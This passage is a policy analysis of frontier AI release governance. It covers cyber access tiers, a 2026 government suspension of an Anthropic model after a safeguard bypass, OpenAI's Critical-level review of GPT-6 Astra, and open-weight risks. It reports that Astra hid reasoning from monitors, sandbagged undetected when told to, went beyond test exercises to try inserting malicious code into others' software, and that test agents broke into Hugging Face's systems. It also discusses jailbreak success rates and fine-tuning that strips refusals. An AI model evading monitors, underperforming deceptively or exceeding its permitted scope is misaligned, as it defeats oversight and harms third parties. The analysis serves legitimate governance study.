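OpenAI also gives vetted customers a less restricted service. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

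OpenAI illustrated its access levels with an already public security flaw. The ordinary model refused to write code to exploit it. At the verified level, the model wrote the code but refused to use it on a live system, while GPT-5.5-Cyber would do both. The safeguards still blocked verified defenders' requests to steal credentials or break into other people's systems.

The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for most security teams, and individuals can also apply if they verify their identity, pay for a plan and use a physical security key. Red is for approved organisations and covers riskier work, such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue members on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or the GPT-6.2 models. A verified individual therefore faces the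 same safeguards as any other customer on OpenAI's strongest models.

CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called OpenAI's approach more open than Anthropic's, though "still carefully gated". The comparison is fair for the middle tier. The two companies are closer at the top tier, where both reserve their least restricted versions for vetted customers. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

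### The June 2026 suspension

The US government forced the most drastic withdrawal of access so far. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told officials several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and a source close to the company said the officials did not object. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an attack.

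Amazon notified Anthropic of the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

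Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to do so, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Because the rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. With stronger customer checks, it could have kept serving Americans.

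In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow and the flaws minor, and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that all companies' safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a rule that one such weakness justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. An executive order issued ten days earlier had created only a voluntary framework for early government access.

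Anthropic's later tests supported its first objection. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the model had done the kind of defensive work it was meant for, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

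A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access. The bypass was probably not the only reason for the directive. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, add that the National Security Agency had wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that officials had approved, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China.

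The legal basis was doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses these models. S&P Global (2026) reports that the directive did not go through an interagency review. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that no such review was required.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government began easing its controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic said that researchers at the government's Center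 for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the whole model had to stay offline for so long.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The reported conditions don't specify how serious another bypass would have to be for the department to reimpose the controls.

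### What evidence should justify withdrawing a model?

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two criteria. But the proposal sets no score at which a developer would withdraw a model. The firmest promise is to begin deploying countermeasures immediately in the worst cases, such as attackers already using a jailbreak to cripple power grids or banks.

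The comparison with weaker models was the most useful evidence in June because it measured marginal risk, the risk beyond what other models and tools already make possible. But it covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. A technique that gets one harmless answer past a filter might, with more work, get a dangerous one. Anthropic replies that minor jailbreaks reach only the safety margin. Testers can check this by trying to extend the technique to attacks that only the strongest models can carry out. If they succeed, the developer should withdraw at least the affected abilities, even if no one has been harmed yet. If several skilled teams try and fail, repairing the filter should be enough.

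While these checks are under way, a pause of a few days is defensible on weak evidence, because a developer can restore a hosted model quickly but nobody can undo a serious attack. The case for a pause weakens as the results come in. Anthropic was already reporting on 12 June that public models could do the same work, and officials could have tested that claim within days.

The directive was also broader than the evidence justified. It took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although the bypass concerned cybersecurity filters that Anthropic had already lifted for them. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send all public cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 during the investigation, much as it was already doing with biology requests. This would not have addressed the government's separate concern about who was using Mythos 5, but the government needed evidence about particular customers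 to support that concern.

### Privacy, unequal access and company discretion

Monitoring requires records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* points out that this overrode earlier contracts under which the company kept nothing. Anthropic replied that it needed the data to detect attacks that run across many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time staff looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

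In September Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer does any human review. This is much better for confidentiality, but it relies on customers to investigate their own staff. Until the system was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention at all, which removed a safeguard before its replacement existed.

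Vetting also favours large and well-connected organisations. A freelance security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, and a foreign hospital could not get Mythos 5.1 in September. OpenAI responds by working through intermediaries. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies and security firms, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, that use its restricted models for clients without giving them access. This reaches more organisations, but only those that can pay for these services.

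Shevlane doubted that unrestricted access would help weaker parties much. Making handcuffs widely available doesn't spread the power to arrest people, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, where a small organisation could protect itself directly with a model that is good at finding security flaws.

The objection about discretion is harder to answer, because the company both writes and applies the rules. OpenAI decides who gets Daybreak using broad factors such as trust and intended use, and paying does not guarantee access. Customers may not even know that a rule has affected them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that some of Fable 5's safeguards, connected with attempts to use Claude to develop competing models, would be invisible to the user. These would make the model less effective without passing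 the request to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Even if that is right, a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the company interfered, and so doesn't know whether there is a decision to appeal.

Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. To share that power, governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules for access. Shevlane also imagined a central organisation that would host many developers' models and decide consistently who could use which abilities. The June directive took the decision away from Anthropic without creating such rules. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill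 switch".

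## How does a test result become a release decision?

The June dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would justify withdrawing a model. Under evaluation-gated release, a company tries to settle such questions before it has a test result. It identifies a harm it fears and sets a capability threshold, which describes the ability a model would need to cause that harm. It then chooses tests to approximate the threshold, and its staff judge whether the model has reached it or might have. If so, the company adds safeguards and tests them too, and someone decides whether to release the model.

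OpenAI took GPT-6 Astra through all of these steps in August and September 2026 and published a long account of them. Astra was the first model it placed at the highest risk level in its safety framework.

### From a feared scenario to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For Astra, OpenAI considered three cyberattacks: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions.

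The framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world ...". An exploit is a working method of attack through a flaw, a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, and hardened systems have extra protections. A model also reaches this level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal.

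OpenAI doesn't define how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened". Still, the wording describes something a tester can watch a model do.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, instead defines its threshold by the resulting harm. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this added harm against a world without generative AI.

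Google's wording is closer to what matters, because a model that can break into browsers does little damage if defenders fix the flaws first. But to apply it, Google has to estimate how many people would attack and how much damage they would do, and it can't learn either by testing the model. An outsider with access to Astra could repeat OpenAI's tests and dispute the finding, whereas a dispute with Google would be about a forecast.

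Google partly compensates with "alert thresholds", warning levels that should trigger a closer look before a model reaches the real threshold. It bases them on test results, expert assessments and other information, but the framework contains no figures for them.

The two companies also differ in what a threshold requires. Google has to protect the model's weights, but its safeguards against misuse apply only to external release. OpenAI's Critical level also restricts work inside the company.

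### What the tests found in Astra

OpenAI uses automated tests for a first indication and slower expert investigations to check it. For biology, it compares the model's scores with those of human experts. On one set of virology questions, the cut-off is 31 percent, roughly the score of a virologist at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 56 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no such cut-offs for hacking, so readers can't tell what score would have counted as safe.

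The best-known result was Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch, and has to develop an attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, and the score combines five attempts.

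OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about some of these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company therefore built an internal version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra's success rate on this version was 31.5 percent, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

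The fall from 100 to 31.5 percent doesn't measure contamination alone, because the second figure counts only working exploits, with no partial credit. A comparison with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, is more informative. OpenAI judged Sol to be below Critical, so the gap between the two models indicates roughly where the company set that threshold.

| Test | Task | Astra (Critical) | GPT-6 Sol (High) |
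|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | 100% | 81.7% |
| Internal version of ExploitBench | Exploit 20 V8 flaws made public from June to August 2026 | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 programs similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The expert investigations matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a hardened browser, though the experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12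 hours.

Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One browser and one operating system are weak evidence for "many" hardened systems, especially given Irregular's result, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet the literal definition. The framework lets OpenAI weigh all the evidence together, and here it used that discretion cautiously. It could use the same discretion to clear a model with worrying scores. A later section covers how well such tests predict real misuse.

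### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It therefore paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights and automatic monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent.

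OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the monitoring eleven days later. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

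OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in training, which it had begun after agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra's test results did not cause the pause. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

It is debatable whether this satisfied the framework, under which OpenAI should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. OpenAI stopped only some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. In its defence, the finding on 7 August was provisional, and the framework separately requires additional safeguards for models forecast to become Critical.

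On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold and, in the same announcement, declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The instruction to halt therefore never clearly applied. A company can always get this result by postponing the formal finding until its safeguards are ready, so such a commitment should apply from the first day the company can't rule out the danger.

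OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

### Is 91.5 percent enough?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It sets no maximum acceptable probability of such harm and no minimum level of confidence in OpenAI's estimate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". Google requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", which is just as open-ended. Google adds that its judgement is partly subjective and should balance safety with innovation.

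OpenAI published a number for one safeguard. In a test of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the prompts (95 percent confidence interval 88.4 to 94.4), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply memorised the answers.

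Blocking 91.5 percent of attempts would not be enough on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within eight attempts and a 90 percent chance within 26. An attack that needed ten forbidden answers would take about 118 requests on average, which a program could send in an afternoon.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the test covered only the model's trained refusals, with the filters switched off. Those 118 requests would include about 108 refusals, which should alert anyone monitoring the account. If a filter also blocked 99 percent of what got past the model, and the two failed independently, about one request in 1,200 would succeed. They may not fail independently, because a disguised request that gets past one could also get past the other. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from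 its filters to make such joint failures less likely.

Attacks on the complete system are better evidence than the refusal rate. OpenAI hired four outside firms to attack the system, and they could see which stage had blocked them. None found a serious jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked forbidden tasks and left the model able to do them well. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, so the company added countermeasures and kept testing. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

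OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the four firms spent, so it is hard to know how much their failure proves. The framework lists a suitable measure, "success per resources", as one way to assess a safeguard. It also requires OpenAI to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. Publishing these thresholds would give "sufficiently minimize" a definite meaning. For example, OpenAI could promise not to release a model if five skilled people with ordinary accounts could get it to produce a working exploit for a hardened browser in 500 hours. The right number is debatable, but outsiders could at least check whether a model meets the threshold.

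### Who could have said no?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, that person can accept the remaining risk, overrule the group or decide without it, and the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse the decision.

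OpenAI reported that, for Astra, the group made a recommendation and leadership then found the safeguards sufficient. The chief executive and the board could therefore have stopped the release, but the people who had examined the evidence most closely could only advise against it. OpenAI didn't publish the group's reasoning or mention whether anyone disagreed.

Nobody outside OpenAI had a formal veto over Astra's release. Irregular and other external evaluators tested the model but had no power over the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay. The government could perhaps have tried export controls again, as it had against Anthropic in June, but it would have been acting from outside OpenAI's process.

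Google's framework is vaguer about who decides. It requires an "appropriate governance function" to approve the remaining risk before external release, but the published document doesn't identify who belongs to it.

### What OpenAI left unresolved

On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra wrote less of this reasoning, left out more incriminating information and had much more control over what it wrote. In one test, researchers told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among reasoning passages of similar length, Astra followed the rules in 60.9 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent.

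Developers who base a release decision on a capability test are assuming that the model did as well as it could. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming.

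Astra's capacity to hide its abilities doesn't undermine the hacking result, since any hidden ability would only make it more dangerous than OpenAI already believed. It matters more for biology, where OpenAI placed Astra below Critical because of low scores. There is no evidence that Astra underperformed on those tests, and OpenAI saw it hide abilities only when asked to. But a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

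External evaluators raised other doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the institute couldn't tell whether it would behave the same way against real targets.

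Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had three days for its tests. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the tests that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore didn't treat the low rates of bad behaviour it observed as substantial evidence either way.

The monitoring of customers' use also had gaps. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour by the model runs while the model is working, so harm can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some software requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, because nothing links one request to the next.

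OpenAI released Astra anyway, because in its tests the model respected restrictions better than its predecessor did. It added that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI hasn't published the limit, so this is another conditional commitment without a number.

### Three rules for an unclear result

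Much of the Astra decision depended on what OpenAI did while it was unsure. A company can release a model unless tests show danger, so an unclear result does not stop the release. It can withhold the model unless tests show it is safe, so an unclear result blocks release until there is better evidence. Or it can treat an unclear result as if it had shown danger, add the safeguards a dangerous model would need, and release the model if they work.

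Suppose 100 models go through testing and ten are dangerous. Five of the ten give clear positive results. Another 15 models give unclear results, and four of those are dangerous. The remaining 80 look safe, but one of them is dangerous.

- **Release unless danger is shown:** 95 models go out without stronger safeguards, including five dangerous ones.
- **Withhold unless safety is shown:** the company holds back the 15 unclear models, 11 of them harmless, until it has better evidence.
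- **Treat an unclear result as positive:** the same 11 harmless models can go out, but with safeguards they don't need.

None of these rules catches a dangerous model that looked safe in testing. Only better tests could do that. The third rule is attractive when strong safeguards exist and cost little. If nobody knows how to build adequate safeguards, it has the same outcome as withholding the model.

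OpenAI and Google each combine these rules, depending on how far a model has got.

| Situation | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show no sign of the threshold | Release unless danger is shown | Release unless danger is shown |
| The result is unclear | Usually treated as positive in practice, though the framework leaves it to judgement | An alert leads to closer study, then to safeguards or a revised alert threshold |
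| The model has reached the threshold | Withhold unless the safeguards are judged sufficient | Withhold from external release unless the remaining risk is judged acceptable |

In Google's framework, a model that reaches no threshold counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches one of the main thresholds, the company has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In that argument, the company can take into account how dangerous other companies' public models already are.

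OpenAI's biology tests show that the way unclear results are counted can change whether a model exceeds a cut-off. Astra refused to answer many questions on one test and scored 63 percent, below the cut-off of 80. A refusal might conceal knowledge, so OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90. Astra then exceeded the cut-off on three of the four tests for the High level instead of two. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, even though two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative.

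OpenAI had taken a similar approach to hacking before Astra. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level. But OpenAI tests less when earlier results are reassuring. It skipped the Critical biology tests for its small model GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level.

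A model is presumed safe enough until it reaches a threshold or the company admits that the model might have reached one. After that, the burden of proof is on the company. OpenAI made this admission about Astra early, but its framework doesn't specify how doubtful a test result must be before the company has to treat it as positive.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI applied its April 2025 framework to Astra. The framework described security controls and examples of safeguards for High models but left the Critical standard for later. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

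On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have been at that level, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting it, but OpenAI gave no date for the new version. It released Astra under the existing version 16 days after making the promise, and by early December it did not appear to have published a replacement. In a separate document issued in May, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

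OpenAI therefore worked out what a Critical model required while it was preparing to release one. Some of this was unavoidable, because the Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses that the company hadn't planned for. But when a company writes a standard for a model it has already built, people may suspect that it fitted the standard to the model. OpenAI could reduce that suspicion for its next Critical model by publishing the new requirements before it has the test results.

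## What should differ when a model's weights will be published?

If someone finds a serious jailbreak in Astra, OpenAI can still retrain a filter, close accounts or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this. It can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

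A company should respond differently to an unclear test result if it plans to publish the model's weights. When OpenAI was unsure whether Astra was dangerous, it treated the model as dangerous, added safeguards and then released it. Few safeguards will last once the weights are public, so the cautious choice is usually to hold the weights back until the evidence is clearer.

### How users can change a published model

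Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo a model's refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write them. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals by accident. Developers can supply separate filters with the weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off. If the developer later fixes a flaw, nobody has to install the new version.

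A licence that forbids misuse rarely prevents it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence prohibited.

Most people who misuse a model would not need the skill to modify it, because one capable team can strip out the refusals and post the result online for ordinary users to download. The expensive hardware that the largest models need gives some protection, but it does little to stop states or rich criminal groups.

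Testing the model as released therefore gives only a lower limit on the danger. Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, and setting lower capability thresholds than for a hosted model. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, developed their framework jointly with Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights and so has a commercial interest in how strict such rules are.

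### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried this kind of test on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025 after a postponement. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

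They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to research questions with a web browser and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

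Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its safety framework, so a retrained gpt-oss that scored below o3 would probably be below High too.

In biology, retraining made a large difference on some tests. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. A company that tested only the released version would have missed this. However, the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests another open model came close.

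Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code in private but would probably expose an attacker on a live network.

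These results may understate what gpt-oss could do. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers can also apply better methods to the same weights for years after OpenAI stopped testing. However, Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models they used for comparison, so gpt-oss's lead over them was probably smaller than it looked.

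### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't settle

Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent.

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fallen short only on this one. Judging a model to be below High therefore seemed to depend heavily on one test of 108 questions. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated models' performance, and trained gpt-oss on similar problems. It also built a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used but never put online.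 All the models it tested still scored below the experts on both tests.

METR (2025) considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented. In the remaining one, it urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether gpt-oss met the condition for its release.

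OpenAI also limited METR's recommendations to those OpenAI could implement within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. That may be reasonable for a review of methods, but it means that METR's involvement was not an endorsement of the release.

Thinking Machines, an American company founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, took a similar approach in 2026 with its open-weight model Inkling. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. The fine-tuned versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models.

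This test is weaker than OpenAI's because it shows what happens when someone removes Inkling's refusals, but not when someone also trains it to hack. Four outside organisations also tested the model, but only FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking. The summary gives no scores, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than usual for an American laboratory.

### Marginal risk

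OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, developed the idea for open models. It proposed judging an open model by the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and closed models, rather than by all the harm it can do. If a new model offers only what people can already get cheaply and easily, publishing it adds little risk.

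The argument for this standard is that withholding such a model would harm legitimate users without stopping attackers, who could download another one. Researchers need weights to study how models work, and hospitals may need to run a model on their own machines to keep records private. Open models can also help cybersecurity teams. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

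The added risk from publishing a model's weights depends heavily on what counts as already available. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into innocent ones. This makes the added risk from gpt-oss look smaller, because someone misusing the real o3 also risked being detected and losing their account. A fairer comparison would discount the closed model's abilities by how hard they are to reach.

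### How small steps add up

The main objection is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose an amateur using today's best open model has a 1 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Every developer publishes a model only if it raises that chance by no more than a quarter over the best open model then available, and each new model raises it by the full quarter.

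| Release | Amateur's chance of success | Increase over the previous model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Today's best model | 1.0% | – |
| 1st | 1.25% | 0.25 |
| 5th | 3.1% | 0.6 |
| 10th | 9.3% | 1.9 |
| 11th | 11.6% | 2.3 |

The eleventh release passes the 10 percent mark that Karnofsky gave as an example of a tripwire, even though every developer has followed the rule. If 1,000 amateurs tried, the expected number of successes would have risen from 10 to 116. With six such releases a year across all developers, the eleventh would come in less than two years.

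Something similar happened on a small scale while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. SecureBio had found that the retrained model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 in biology. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making the model any safer. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels this way, without any clear jump.

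A ceiling measured from a fixed date would prevent this. An agreement never to exceed three times today's risk, for example, would rule out the fifth release. A defender of marginal risk can reply that one developer would achieve little by respecting the ceiling alone, because its rivals would publish the fifth model anyway. This reply is right but incomplete, and it is the best argument for a law or an agreement among developers. But a developer also influences what its rivals do. Each release makes the next one look less risky by comparison, and may help to build it. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

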